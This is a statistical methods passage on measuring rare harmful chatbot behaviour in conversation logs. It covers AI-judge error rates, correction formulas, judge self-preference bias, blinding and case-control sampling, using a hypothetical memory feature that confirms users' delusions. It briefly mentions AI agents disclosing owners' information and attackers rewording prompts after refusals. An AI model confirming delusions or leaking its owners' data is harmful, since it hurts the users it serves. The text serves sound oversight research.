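Suppose the judge in the memory log has a sensitivity of 90% and gives one false alarm per 10,000 harmless conversations. It flags 749 of the 832 true cases and about 1,000 harmless conversations. It labels 99.99% of all conversations correctly, yet only 43% of those it flags are harmful. OpenAI says its own monitoring must tolerate some false positives to achieve useful recall, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. In *Evaluating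 algorithmic approaches to rare disease case-finding*, algorithms that searched health records had a median specificity of 99.9966%, which means their false-alarm rate was about a third of the invented judge's, but only about 3% of the patients they flagged had the disease.

False alarms matter more than missed cases when a harm is rare, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show with a short derivation. Let f be the false-alarm rate. Subtracting R from the share flagged and dividing by R gives the relative error in the measured risk:

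f / R − (1 − Se + f).

The relative error from missed cases, 1 − Se, can never exceed 100%, but the relative error from false alarms, f / R, grows without limit as the harm becomes rarer. With a true prevalence of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the measured prevalence is 90% too high. In the memory log it is 110% too high, at 17.5 per 100,000 instead of 8.3.

The false alarms also dilute the effect of memory:

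| Topic | Memory | True cases flagged | False alarms | Apparent risk per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | On | 432 | 120 | 46.0 |
| Personal | Off | 144 | 80 | 28.0 |
| Other | On | 58 | 160 | 13.6 |
| Other | Off | 115 | 640 | 11.8 |

After adjustment for topic as before, the apparent risk is 20.1 per 100,000 with memory on and 15.0 with it off. The risk ratio falls from 2 to 1.34 because false alarms add 10 per 100,000 to both risks.

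The ratio is 1.64 for personal topics and 1.15 for others, so an investigator might conclude that memory is mainly a problem in personal conversations, although it doubles the risk in both. An investigator who neither adjusted for topic nor checked the flagged conversations would get a ratio of 2.02, which is very close to the true value of 2, but only because two large errors cancel.

The rarer the outcome, the more specificity a study needs. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* considers event rates of 10% and 5%, measured with 90% sensitivity and only 95% specificity. The true ratio of 2 then appears as 1.46. In the memory log, the same sensitivity and specificity would make a true ratio of 2 appear as 1.001.

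### Correcting the totals or confirming the cases

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula for the share flagged can be solved for R. Rogan and Gladen published the result in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

R = (share flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

With memory on, this gives (0.0002008 − 0.0001) / 0.8999, or 11.2 per 100,000. With memory off, it gives 5.6, and the ratio is 2 again.

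In practice, the false-alarm rate has to come from human labels. If people read 10,000 random harmless conversations, they should expect to find one false alarm. If they find exactly one, the correction works perfectly. If they find none, the correction leaves the ratio at 1.34, and if they find two, the corrected risk with memory off is negative. To estimate the rate to within 10%, they would have to read nearly 4 million harmless conversations. Lee and colleagues derive the best way to divide a limited number of labels between harmless and harmful conversations, which for this judge is about 180 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

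*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It has people label a random subset, measures how far the judge's average on that subset is from theirs, and subtracts that difference from the judge's average for the full log. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. But a random subset of 2,000 conversations from the memory log would contain, on average, 0.17 harmful ones. The Rogan-Gladen correction can use a validation set in which harmful examples are much more common than in the log, and Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

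Reading every flagged conversation is usually better. All 1,000 false alarms are among the 1,749 conversations that the judge flagged, so reading those can remove every false alarm. This also works well because some judges err by reporting harm too often. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), two reviewers checked an AI judge's verdicts on 200 responses. The judge reported harm more often than the reviewers did, but they agreed with all its "no harm" verdicts.

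Once readers have rejected every false alarm, the second term in the formula disappears. The measured risk is Se × R₁ with memory on and Se × R₀ with it off, so their ratio is

(Se × R₁) / (Se × R₀) = R₁ / R₀.

If investigators count only confirmed cases, and the judge misses the same share of cases with and without the exposure, the missed cases don't bias the risk ratio. *Exploring the potential of German claims data to identify incident lung cancer* gives this as the reason for prioritizing specificity over sensitivity in its search algorithm.

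In the memory log, the 749 confirmed cases give risks of 10.1 and 5.0 per 100,000. Both are a tenth too low, but their ratio is still 2. The estimated number of harms that switching memory off would prevent falls from 272 to 245, but the share prevented stays at 33%.

The judge's sensitivity can differ between topics without biasing the ratio within each topic, as long as it does not depend on memory. But if memory's effect differed between topics, the overall ratio would be pulled towards the ratios in topics where the judge finds a larger share of the cases.

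Human readers also make mistakes, and if they wrongly accept 5% of the false alarms, the ratio falls to 1.91. Using several readers helps. At Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues work, a majority vote of three readers scored about three points higher than a single reader on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

An investigator who can't read every flagged conversation can read a random sample, but must calculate the confirmed share separately for each combination of topic and memory setting. Multiplying every count by the overall confirmed share of 43% would leave the ratio at 1.34. The true shares range from 15% for other conversations with memory off to 78% for personal conversations with memory on. They differ even though the judge is equally accurate in every group, because a larger share of flagged conversations are truly harmful where harm is more common.

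### Judges that react to the exposure

According to *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, researchers need to justify assuming equal error rates in the groups they compare. This is often hard for AI logs. Suppose the judge can read the stored notes, which show that a user has believed for months that neighbours are spying on them. The judge might then recognise 95% of replies that confirm a delusion when memory is on, but only 70% when it is off. Even if readers confirm every flagged case, a true ratio of 2 would be measured as 2 × 0.95 / 0.70, or about 2.7. If memory had no effect, the measured ratio would be about 1.4. Reading the flagged conversations cannot fix this, because the missed cases are not among them.

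The obvious precaution is *blinding* the judge by hiding the model version, the date, the memory setting and anything else that reveals the exposure. Human readers should be blinded to the same details and to the judge's verdict. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the raters checking an AI judge saw neither its verdict nor which method had produced each response.

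An authorship label alone can change a judge's scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score selections of story constraints, which carry no trace of a model's writing style. Without labels, the models did not favour their own selections. With labels, they scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true.

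Hiding the label does much less with ordinary text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight judges rank answers to the same 200 medical questions with and without the models' names. The bias towards a judge's own answers was 1.240 on the study's ranking scale with names hidden, and revealing the names lowered it by only 0.094. The judges were probably responding to style, formatting or habits of reasoning, which an investigator cannot hide without rewriting the reply. A judge from the same family as the new model version might therefore miss more of the new version's harms than of the old version's. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that a judge may also favour its own family partly because those answers are better. Comparing the judge's scores cannot separate bias from a real difference in quality.

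Blinding can also introduce errors. A reply such as "yes, this fits what you told me in March" may confirm a delusion that appears only in the stored notes. If the investigator hides the notes from the judge, the judge will miss such cases, but only when memory is on.

Investigators therefore need to measure the judge's errors separately for exposed and unexposed conversations. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a comparison in which shared error rates made the estimate worse. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions with known answers, and Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. One AI judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 0.127 lower. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used a single set of error rates for both models put it 0.330 lower (95% confidence interval for Gemma minus Qwen, −0.493 to −0.194). When both models get the same correction,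 the specificity terms cancel in the subtraction, so the correction only divides the raw gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That number is small for a weak judge, and here dividing by it multiplied the gap by about 2.6.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −0.635 to +0.528, too wide to be useful. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model, estimated the gap at 0.149, which was in the right direction but too large. Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each model and the difference between them. A small difference doesn't guarantee that a shared correction is safe. On maths questions, the data were compatible with no difference in the judge's accuracy, yet the shared correction still estimated a gap of −0.089 with apparent certainty when the true gap was +0.003.

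For the memory study, about 100 known harmful conversations per memory setting would be enough to estimate the ratio of the judge's two sensitivities to within roughly 10%. These conversations have to be identified without using the judge's flags, since the judge has by definition detected everything it flagged. They could be written as tests, though the judge might detect those more easily than real ones.

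The judge should also stay the same throughout the log. In Dobi and colleagues' comparison, recall varied by as much as 18 percentage points between leading models. If a company replaced its judge in the same week as its chatbot, the change in recall could look like an effect of the new chatbot.

### Looking below the screen

A screen that discards conversations outright gives no indication of how many harms it missed. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) checked both sides of its classifier, which looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. Human annotators agreed with the classifier on 463 of 600 flagged posts and found 6 disclosures among 361 unflagged ones. The paper reports the latter as a false negative rate of 1.7%, but this is the share of unflagged posts that were disclosures, not the share of disclosures that the classifier missed. The two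 differ greatly when most items are unflagged. In the memory log, 1.7% of the unflagged conversations would be about 170,000 missed cases, compared with the 749 that the judge found. The judge actually misses 83, or one in 120,000 unflagged conversations, so people reading a plain random sample would have almost no chance of finding them.

Dobi and colleagues use a more efficient design at Pinterest to estimate what share of each day's views goes to content that breaks a given policy. Existing safety models give every item a risk score, and the system draws items with probability p proportional to

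views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and the small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring items some chance of selection. An AI model labels the drawn items as violations (1) or not (0). Each item's contribution is then divided by its probability of selection:

prevalence = Σ (views × label / p) / Σ (views / p).

Pinterest sets both exponents to 1. If two items have the same number of views and scores of 0.5 and 0.05, the first is about ten times as likely to enter the sample but counts about a tenth as much. The scores focus labelling on likely violations but don't determine what counts as a violation.

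Over a year of daily use, sampling with the scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the labelled sample as sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and 10,000 labels, using the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Making the scores much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but introduced almost no bias. Setting γ to 4, which makes the sampling rely more heavily on the scores, produced a sample with 20% violations. However, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ set to 1, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated the estimate.

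The same thing could easily happen in the memory log. If readers found one missed case in a conversation that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, it would count as 10,000 cases, far more than the 749 already confirmed. A false alarm on such a conversation would have the same effect. For this reason, when Pinterest sees a sudden rise, its staff run the labelling again and send the most influential violations to policy experts before accepting the change.

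Pinterest's human checks use a random part of the same sample, so they measure the labeller's error rates on the content that people view. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the Rogan-Gladen correction once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the memory log, the false-alarm rate is 57% of the measured prevalence. Pinterest can also break down a single sample by country, content age and other characteristics. An investigator could likewise break down a sample of conversations by topic and memory setting, and use the human labels to estimate how many cases the judge missed in each group.

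## Drawing controls from the whole base: case-base sampling

Once readers have confirmed the cases, the investigator draws controls. In case-base sampling, they come at random from the whole log, so a harmful conversation can count as both a case and a control.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose readers have found all 832 cases in the memory log and no records are missing. The investigator draws ten controls per case, or 8,320 in total, so people have to classify the topic of about 9,150 conversations instead of 10 million. Ignoring topic gives the same misleading result as it did in the full log. Memory was on in 544 cases and off in 288. On average, a sample of this size contains 2,329 controls with memory on and 5,991 with it off, so the odds ratio is (544/288) / (2,329/5,991) = 4.86.

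### Weighting the sample

Penning de Vries and Groenwold remove the confounding with inverse probability weights, which they calculate from the controls alone and apply to both cases and controls. A unit's weight is one divided by the share of controls with the same exposure, among controls with the same confounders. About 60% of the controls on personal topics had memory on, so a personal conversation with memory on gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

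| Topic | Memory | Cases | Controls | Weight | Weighted cases | Weighted controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | On | 480 | 998 | 1.67 | 800 | 1,664 |
| Personal | Off | 160 | 666 | 2.50 | 400 | 1,664 |
| Other | On | 64 | 1,331 | 5.00 | 320 | 6,656 |
| Other | Off | 128 | 5,325 | 1.25 | 160 | 6,656 |

The weighted cases add up to 1,120 with memory on and 560 with it off. The weighted controls add up to 8,320 for each setting. The weighted odds ratio is therefore (1,120/560) / (8,320/8,320) = 2, which is the true effect.

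The two weighted case totals are the numbers of harms the log would have contained with memory on in all 10 million conversations (1,120) and with memory off in all of them (560).

### Why the weights work

Let S be 1 if a unit becomes a control. The theorem assumes consistency, exchangeability and positivity, plus one condition on the sampling:

Pr[S=1 | A, L] = δ,

where δ is a constant above zero. In other words, selection as a control does not depend on the exposure or the confounders. Under these conditions, the weighted odds ratio equals the causal risk ratio, Pr[Y(1)=1] / Pr[Y(0)=1]. The harm does not have to be rare. The proof has three steps.

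1. *The controls give the right weights.* The weights should use Pr[A=a | L], the share of the whole base with exposure a at each level of the confounders. The investigator sees this share only among controls. Since every unit had the same chance δ of selection, the share is the same in both.
2. *The weighted controls balance.* Suppose the base has N units at level l of the confounders. On average, δ × N × Pr[A=1 | l] of them become exposed controls. Each one has a weight of 1/Pr[A=1 | l], so together they count as δ × N. The unexposed controls at that level also count as δ × N, and the weighted odds of exposure among controls are therefore 1.
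3. *The weighted cases give the ratio.* The same level contains N × Pr[A=1 | l] × Pr[Y=1 | A=1, l] exposed cases. Weighting cancels the middle factor. Consistency and exchangeability then turn what remains into N × Pr[Y(1)=1 | l], the number of harms that would have occurred at that level if every unit had been exposed. Adding up the levels gives the total for the whole base, and the unexposed cases give the total without exposure in the same way.

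Because the weighted controls always balance, they affect the answer only through the weights. A badly drawn control sample therefore does its damage by distorting the weights. Suppose the investigator draws controls only from conversations with at least ten turns, and memory raises the share that get that far from 20% to 30% on every topic. The odds of exposure among controls are then about 1.7 times too high, since (0.30/0.20) is 1.5

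 and, in this example, a spam filter also removes one in eight of the long conversations with memory off, which adds a factor of 8/7. The estimate falls from 2 to 1.17, although the investigator drew at random from what was left.

### When controls come only from harmless conversations

Survivor sampling draws controls only from the harmless conversations, and it estimates a different quantity from case-base sampling. Within one level of the confounders L, the exposure odds among these survivors equal the odds in the base multiplied by Pr[Y(1)=0 | L] / Pr[Y(0)=0 | L]. Dividing the cases' exposure odds by the survivors' therefore gives the *conditional* causal odds ratio, which compares the odds of harm under the two settings among units with the same confounders.

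The *marginal* odds ratio compares the whole population under the two settings, and survivor sampling does not identify it. The weights should reflect how common the exposure is among all units with given confounders, but survivor sampling measures only how common it is among units that escaped harm. Penning de Vries and Groenwold prove this with two populations that differ only in how common the outcome is and in how many survivors the investigator samples. In both, a confounder is present in 30% of cases and 50% of non-cases, and exposure is related to the confounder and the outcome in the same way.

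| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with the outcome | 10% | 20% |
| Share of survivors sampled | 10% | 22.5% |
| Cases as a share of the sample | 10/19 | 10/19 |
| Marginal causal odds ratio | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Marginal causal risk ratio | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The two samples have identical distributions, so no analysis of the sample alone can tell which population it came from. The populations' odds ratios differ slightly, and their risk ratios, calculated here from the two population distributions, differ more. An investigator who knows what fraction of survivors entered the sample can tell the populations apart, and a company sampling its own log would normally know that fraction.

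At 8 harms per 100,000 conversations, excluding cases from the controls hardly matters. The 8,320 controls drawn from the whole base contain 0.7 cases on average, so excluding cases usually changes at most one control. Even for personal topics, where the risk is highest, the odds ratio is 2.0004.

When an outcome is common, the odds ratio differs noticeably from the risk ratio. In *Risk Ratio and Risk Difference Estimation in Case-cohort Studies*, Noma, Misumi and Tanaka (2023) analysed 3,915 children with a kidney cancer, which returned within three years in 15.4% of them. The odds ratio for recurrence with an unfavourable tumour type was 3.66, while the risk ratio was 2.61.

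Odds ratios can also create the appearance of confounding. In Pearce's imaginary cohort, men and women are equally likely to be exposed, so sex is not a confounder. The risk ratio is 2.00 for men, for women and overall. The odds ratio is 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women, and adjusting for sex changes the overall odds ratio from 2.43 to 2.50. An investigator who looks for confounders by checking whether adjustment changes the estimate could wrongly conclude that sex is one. Sampling controls from the whole base avoids this, because the resulting odds ratio estimates the risk ratio.

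Pearce adds that the odds can be large in some subgroups even when they are small overall, particularly when the analysis adjusts for many variables. A log could contain such a subgroup if a few users have found a prompt that produces the harm half the time.

### How many controls to draw

More controls make the estimate more precise, but the gains shrink quickly. If the exposure is about equally common among cases and controls, the variance of the log odds ratio is proportional to 1 + 1/M, where M is the number of controls per case. The efficiency compared with unlimited controls is then M/(M+1), which is 50% for one control per case, 80% for four and 91% for ten. Epidemiologists often stop at four for this reason. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* puts the gain from a fifth control at 4%.

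Statisticians working with very large datasets have reached a similar conclusion. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) shows that the information in rare-events data grows with the number of cases, and that discarding most of the controls may not reduce efficiency. *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models* (2026) restates that this holds only if enough controls remain.

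In the memory log, the rule of thumb is too optimistic:

| Controls per case | M/(M+1) | Efficiency in the memory log | 95% interval around the ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 1.52 to 2.63 |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 1.65 to 2.42 |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 1.69 to 2.37 |
| 50 | 98% | 96% | 1.71 to 2.34 |
| Whole log | 100% | 100% | 1.71 to 2.33 |

Personal conversations account for 77% of the cases but only 20% of the controls, so ten controls per case overall works out to 2.6 per case for personal topics and about 35 for the rest. Drawing 4,160 controls from each topic instead would raise the efficiency from 82% to 91% with no extra reading. The weights would still be correct, because they depend only on how common memory is within each topic, and the weighted controls would still balance.

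This requires knowing the topic before the draw. If only a quick automatic label is available, the investigator can sample within its categories, but must then weight each control by one divided by its chance of selection. *Causal effect estimation on restricted mean survival time under case-cohort design* describes the medical version, in which researchers stratify the draw on variables they know for everyone, such as age, that may be correlated with the variables that are expensive to measure.

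Rare exposures also require more controls. If memory were on in only 1% of conversations, one control per case would give about eight exposed controls, and the number could easily be five or eleven by chance. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (2026) recommends keeping every case and choosing controls in a way that preserves rare features. Selection then depends on the exposure, which violates the theorem's sampling condition. Here too, each control needs a weight of one over its chance of selection.

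A third exception applies to investigators who test many exposures at once. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case* that the four-control rule assumes the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Someone screening 20,000 internal features of a model might use a threshold of 0.05/20,000, or 2.5 in a million. At that threshold, a study with a 20% chance of detecting an effect with one control per case has a 57% chance with four and 76% with fifty. At the usual threshold, going from one control per case to a hundred would raise the chance only from 20% to 35%.

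### Several conversations from one user

The intervals above treat conversations as independent, but the same user may have many of them. Suppose the 832 cases come from 208 users with four cases each. In the worst case, a user's four cases provide no more information than one, and the interval with ten controls per case widens from 1.69–2.37 to 1.46–2.74.

Most of this problem comes from the cases, so drawing more controls does little to help. If 500,000 users had 20 conversations each, only about 130 of the 8,320 controls would share a user with another control.

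The usual remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling users rather than conversations. The investigator repeatedly draws users at random with replacement, includes all the sampled conversations of each user drawn, and recalculates the weights and the ratio each time. If a single user has a large share of the cases, the analysis is also worth repeating without that user.

### One control sample for several harms

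A random sample of the base does not depend on which harm is under study, so the same sample can provide controls for every harm, as Noma and colleagues note. This matters because reading conversations to identify their topics takes the most work here. For five harms with 832 cases each, using a shared control sample requires at most 12,480 readings, while five separate studies of the same size would require 45,760.

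*Case-cohort design in practice*, which describes the MORGAM Project's research on cardiovascular disease, adds that researchers can settle the outcome's definition later. If clinicians narrow the definition of a confirmed delusion, the investigator must review the cases again but can keep the controls. Survivor sampling lacks this advantage because a new definition changes which conversations count as survivors.

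When all five harms share the same controls, a sampling error in the controls also affects all five estimates. If the control sample happens to include too few conversations with memory on, memory will look worse for every harm, so five elevated ratios will not be five independent pieces of evidence.

### Using what the log already records

In the memory study, the investigator uses the controls to estimate how common memory is and which topics go with each setting. If the system records the memory setting of every conversation, the investigator can count how often memory was on instead of estimating it. Memory was on in 2.8 million conversations and off in 7.2 million, so the investigator can scale the two groups of controls to match those totals and needs the controls only to estimate the topics. This raises the efficiency of the 8,320 controls from 82% to 89%. Without the recorded totals,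 reaching 89% would take nearly 15,000 controls.

The gain in precision depends on whether the variable of interest is known for the whole cohort or only for the sample. Noma and colleagues drew 10,000 simulated samples from their cancer data and used information on the full cohort to adjust the sampling weights. For tumour stage, known for every child, the standard deviation of the estimated log risk ratio fell from 0.100 to as little as 0.053. For the expert tissue diagnosis, which the simulated studies had only for sampled children, it fell from 0.067 to 0.064. An investigator who has to rerun conversations to find out whether an internal feature was active would know this only for the sampled conversations, so complete metadata on other variables may help little.

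### From ratios to absolute risks

A ratio of 2 could mean two harms per million conversations instead of one, or 20% instead of 10%. Finding the absolute risks requires knowing how much of the base each control represents. In the memory log, that is 10,000,000/8,320, or about 1,202 conversations. The 998 personal controls with memory on therefore represent about 1.2 million conversations, and the 480 cases among those conversations give a risk of 40 per 100,000. For the whole log, dividing the weighted cases by 10 million gives a risk of 11.2 per 100,000 if memory were on in every conversation and 5.6 per 100,000 if it were off.

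An outside auditor might receive the sample without the size of the log, but know the overall rate of harm. Islam and Latif (2026), in *A Unified Three-Stage Weighting Framework for Causal Inference and Mediation Analysis*, use that rate to rebuild the population before adjusting for confounders. If π is the overall rate and p is the share of cases in the sample, the weights are

π / p for each case, and (1 − π) / (1 − p) for each control.

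With a rate of 8.32 per 100,000 and ten controls per case, each control counts about 1,200 times as much as a case, which matches the figure from the sampling fraction. Any error in the rate carries over to both absolute risks. Mistakenly using a rate per turn for a sample of conversations would usually make both risks much too low.

Islam and Latif also estimate an unknown rate by comparing the mix of characteristics in the sample with the mix in the population, which they take from outside data. In a test on a US health survey, they sampled 1,146 people and estimated that 11.4% of the population had cardiovascular disease. The true figure was 11.1%.

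This is unlikely to work for rare harms. The 832 cases change the share of personal conversations in the memory log by less than 0.005 percentage points, which is about 90 times smaller than the standard error of that share among 8,320 controls (0.44 percentage points).

Chui and Lee estimate the rate from the sample, using the number of cases among the controls. They recommend the method when that number is large enough. The method cannot give absolute risks when the number is zero, and about half of all control samples from the memory log would contain no cases. So for rare harms, the auditor has to ask the company for the size of the log or the overall rate.

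Sampling becomes more complicated when users are followed over time and can enter the control sample more than once. In *Scalable Counterfactual Risk Estimation for Rare Events in Longitudinal Data*, Yin, Mitra and colleagues (2026) keep every case, sample controls at each time point, and choose weights that give every person the same expected total. Suppose 1,000 users produce ten cases in each of two weeks, and the investigator draws 50 controls each week. One valid solution gives each case a weight of 1, ignores the first week's controls, and gives each of the second week's controls a weight of 19.6, so that together they represent the 980 users who remained free of harm. Other solutions use both weeks' controls. Yin and colleagues applied the approach to suicide risk in the health records of about 130,000 people, where repeatedly fitting models to the full data was slow.

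### The share of harms that the condition caused

The company may also want to know how many of the 544 harmful conversations with memory on would have been harmless without it. The *probability of necessity* is the share of exposed cases in which the harm would not have occurred without the exposure. Sui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Causal Attribution under Case-Control Sampling*, show how to estimate it from case-control data. With controls from the whole base, their formula reduces to

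(all cases − weighted unexposed cases) / exposed cases = (832 − 560) / 544 = 50%.

This fraction divides the 272 harms that switching memory off would prevent by the number of cases with memory on, instead of by all cases. With ten controls per case, the 95% interval for the 50% estimate runs from about 40% to 58%.

This calculation does not require the size of the log or the overall rate of harm. Sui and colleagues draw their controls from people without the disease, so their exact formula requires the overall rate of disease. They also give an approximation for rare outcomes that does not require this rate. They tested both formulas on 4,266 African children with moderate-to-severe diarrhoea and 6,000 controls, assuming that 8% of children have the disease. For children with diarrhoea who were infected with rotavirus, the exact formula gave a probability of necessity of 74%, and the approximation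 gave 82%. For the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, they gave 41% and 46%. In the memory log, the two formulas would differ by less than 0.02%.

To read the 50% as the share that memory caused, we must also assume *monotonicity*, that the exposure never prevents the harm. Sui and colleagues consider this reasonable for infections and diarrhoea. It is harder to defend for memory, because a stored note that a user has a history of psychosis could make the model more careful.

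Without monotonicity, 50% is only a lower bound, because 272 is the number of harms memory caused minus the number it prevented. Memory could have caused all 544 harms and prevented 272 in other conversations. The sample fits this equally well as it fits memory causing 272 harms and preventing none, so the share of exposed cases that memory caused could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

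## Drawing controls at the moment of each harm: risk-set sampling

Among personal conversations in the memory log, the risk of harm is 40 per 100,000 with memory on and 20 per 100,000 with it off. Memory could double the risk by making each reply twice as dangerous, or by keeping people talking twice as long without changing the danger of each reply. Case-base sampling cannot distinguish these explanations because it counts each conversation once, regardless of its length. Risk-set sampling instead compares conversations that have reached the same point.

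Suppose the assistant confirms a delusion at turn 14. The investigator lists every conversation that reached turn 14 without an earlier harm, which epidemiologists call the *risk set*, and draws perhaps four of them at random as controls. A conversation that ended at turn 9 is not on the list because it could not have produced a harm at turn 14. The investigator records each control's exposure up to turn 14 and ignores anything later. If the next case occurs at turn 31 of another conversation, the investigator makes a new list for turn 31 and draws new controls from it.

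One of the four controls may itself have a harmful output at turn 20. It then becomes a case too, but it remains a control for the earlier case because it was still running without harm at turn 14. Excluding every future case from the controls would make the design close to survivor sampling.

A conversation can also serve as a control more than once. *Nested case–control sampling without replacement* (Shin and Saegusa, 2024) studies a variant that removes earlier controls from later draws, so the same amount of reading covers more distinct conversations. Removing them changes which conversations are eligible and can bias the standard analysis, so Shin and Saegusa weight each control according to its chance of selection.

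### Choosing the clock

"The same point" could mean the same turn, the same number of tokens, the same task or the same date.

| Clock | What a case and its controls share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Number of replies so far | Amount of text, date |
| Tokens | Amount of text so far | Number of replies, date |
| Tasks | Number of jobs the agent has started | Commands per job, kind of job |
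| Calendar time | Date, and whatever the company had deployed by then | How far the conversation has got |

A clock that counts turns suits a harm that any reply might contain. A clock that counts tokens suits a harm that might become more likely as the context fills up, but it rules out studying context length itself as a cause, because every case would have the same context length as its controls. The exposure can also add to the token count. If memory loads 3,000 tokens of notes at the start and a typical exchange takes 500, a token clock compares the first turn of a conversation with memory to the seventh turn of one without.

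The task number works well for agents when they all do the same tasks in the same order, as in Jiang and Colditz's cohort. It works less well in a deployed product, where one agent's third task might be a spreadsheet and another's a database migration.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) measures time differently, as the number of responses a model generates to a prompt before the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent, every attempt has the same chance of being unsafe. That chance can change when a chatbot takes earlier attempts into account or when an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal.

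The theorems below measure time from the start of each conversation. An investigator can still control for the date, for example by choosing controls that reached turn 14 in the same week as the case. This also prevents a model release from confounding the comparison.

### The theorem for exposure at the start

Penning de Vries and Groenwold prove one result for an exposure set at the start and another for an exposure sustained throughout. For the first, let Yₖ be 1 if harm has occurred before turn k, and let Sₖ be 1 if the investigator selects the conversation as a control at turn k. The first turn is k = 0. The target is the hazard ratio

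Pr[Yₖ₊₁(1)=1 | Yₖ(1)=0] / Pr[Yₖ₊₁(0)=1 | Yₖ(0)=0].

The numerator is the chance of harm at turn k, given none so far, if memory had been on at the start. The theorem needs consistency, exchangeability and positivity, with the first two applying to the outcome at every turn instead of only at the end. It adds two conditions:

- *Constant sampling*: at every turn, each conversation still free of harm has the same chance δ of becoming a control, whatever its exposure or confounders.
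- *Constant hazards*: the chance of harm at the next turn is always θ₁ with the exposure and always θ₀ without it.

The investigator gives every conversation an inverse probability weight, as in case-base sampling, and counts each control as many times as it was drawn. Dividing the weighted odds of exposure among cases by the weighted odds among controls gives θ₁/θ₀.

To see why, let T₁ be the expected number of turns at risk if every conversation had the exposure. The weighted number of exposed cases is then θ₁ × T₁ and the weighted number of exposed controls is δ × T₁, so their ratio is θ₁/δ. The same calculation without the exposure gives θ₀/δ. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels δ and leaves θ₁/θ₀, whether or not the harm is rare.

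In their 2021 preprint, Penning de Vries and Groenwold write that the weights come from controls with S = 1. Risk-set sampling has a separate S for every turn, so a reader could easily take this to mean all the controls together. The published version specifies S₀, the controls drawn at the first turn. Those controls show how common the exposure was at the start. Later controls come only from conversations that had been free of harm until then, and the exposure may have influenced which conversations those were.

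This harm is so rare that excluding conversations where it has already occurred hardly changes the mix, so the two sets of weights nearly agree if nothing else ends conversations early. The larger practical problem is that the first turn supplies few controls. If the 832 cases were spread evenly over 20 turns, with ten controls per case, only 416 of the 8,320 controls would come from the first turn. The investigator can estimate the weights more precisely by drawing an extra random sample of opening turns, which amounts to a small case-base sample.

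### When the danger rises with the turn number

Investigators usually draw a fixed number of controls per case. The chance that a running conversation is selected at a given turn is then that number times the share of running conversations that go wrong at that turn. If the hazard rises during a conversation, so does the chance of selection, and the constant-sampling condition fails. In an appendix, Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that a fixed number of controls satisfies the condition only if the overall hazard stays the same from turn to turn.

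Suppose a new log contains a million conversations, half of them with memory. Every conversation with memory lasts 20 turns, but half of those without it stop after ten. Without memory, the hazard is 1 per 100,000 in each of the first ten turns and 4 per 100,000 in each later turn. Memory doubles the hazard at every turn. The investigator draws four controls per case.

| Turns | Memory | Turns at risk | Cases | Controls |
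|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | On | 5,000,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 1–10 | Off | 5,000,000 | 50 | 300 |
| 11–20 | On | 5,000,000 | 400 | 1,333 |
| 11–20 | Off | 2,500,000 | 100 | 667 |

A conversation is more than four times as likely to become a control at a late turn as at an early one. If the investigator pools all the turns, the odds ratio is (500/150) / (1,633/967) = 1.97. Sampling the same fraction of conversations at every turn would satisfy the first condition but make the estimate less accurate. The controls would then reflect the turns at risk, 10 million with memory and 7.5 million without, and the odds ratio would be 2.5. Harm is more likely at late turns, and conversations with memory have more of them, so the overall rate ratio mixes the effect of memory with the effect of late turns.

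Comparing cases and controls only within the same turn solves both problems. In the first ten turns, the ratio is (100/50) / (300/300) = 2. In the last ten, it is (400/100) / (1,333/667) = 2. The number of controls drawn at a turn and the underlying danger of that turn both cancel, because each affects exposed and unexposed conversations equally. In practice, an investigator would use conditional logistic regression, which compares each case only with its own controls. To combine the turns into one number, the investigator now has to assume only that the hazard ratio is constant, and the hazards can rise or fall from turn to turn.

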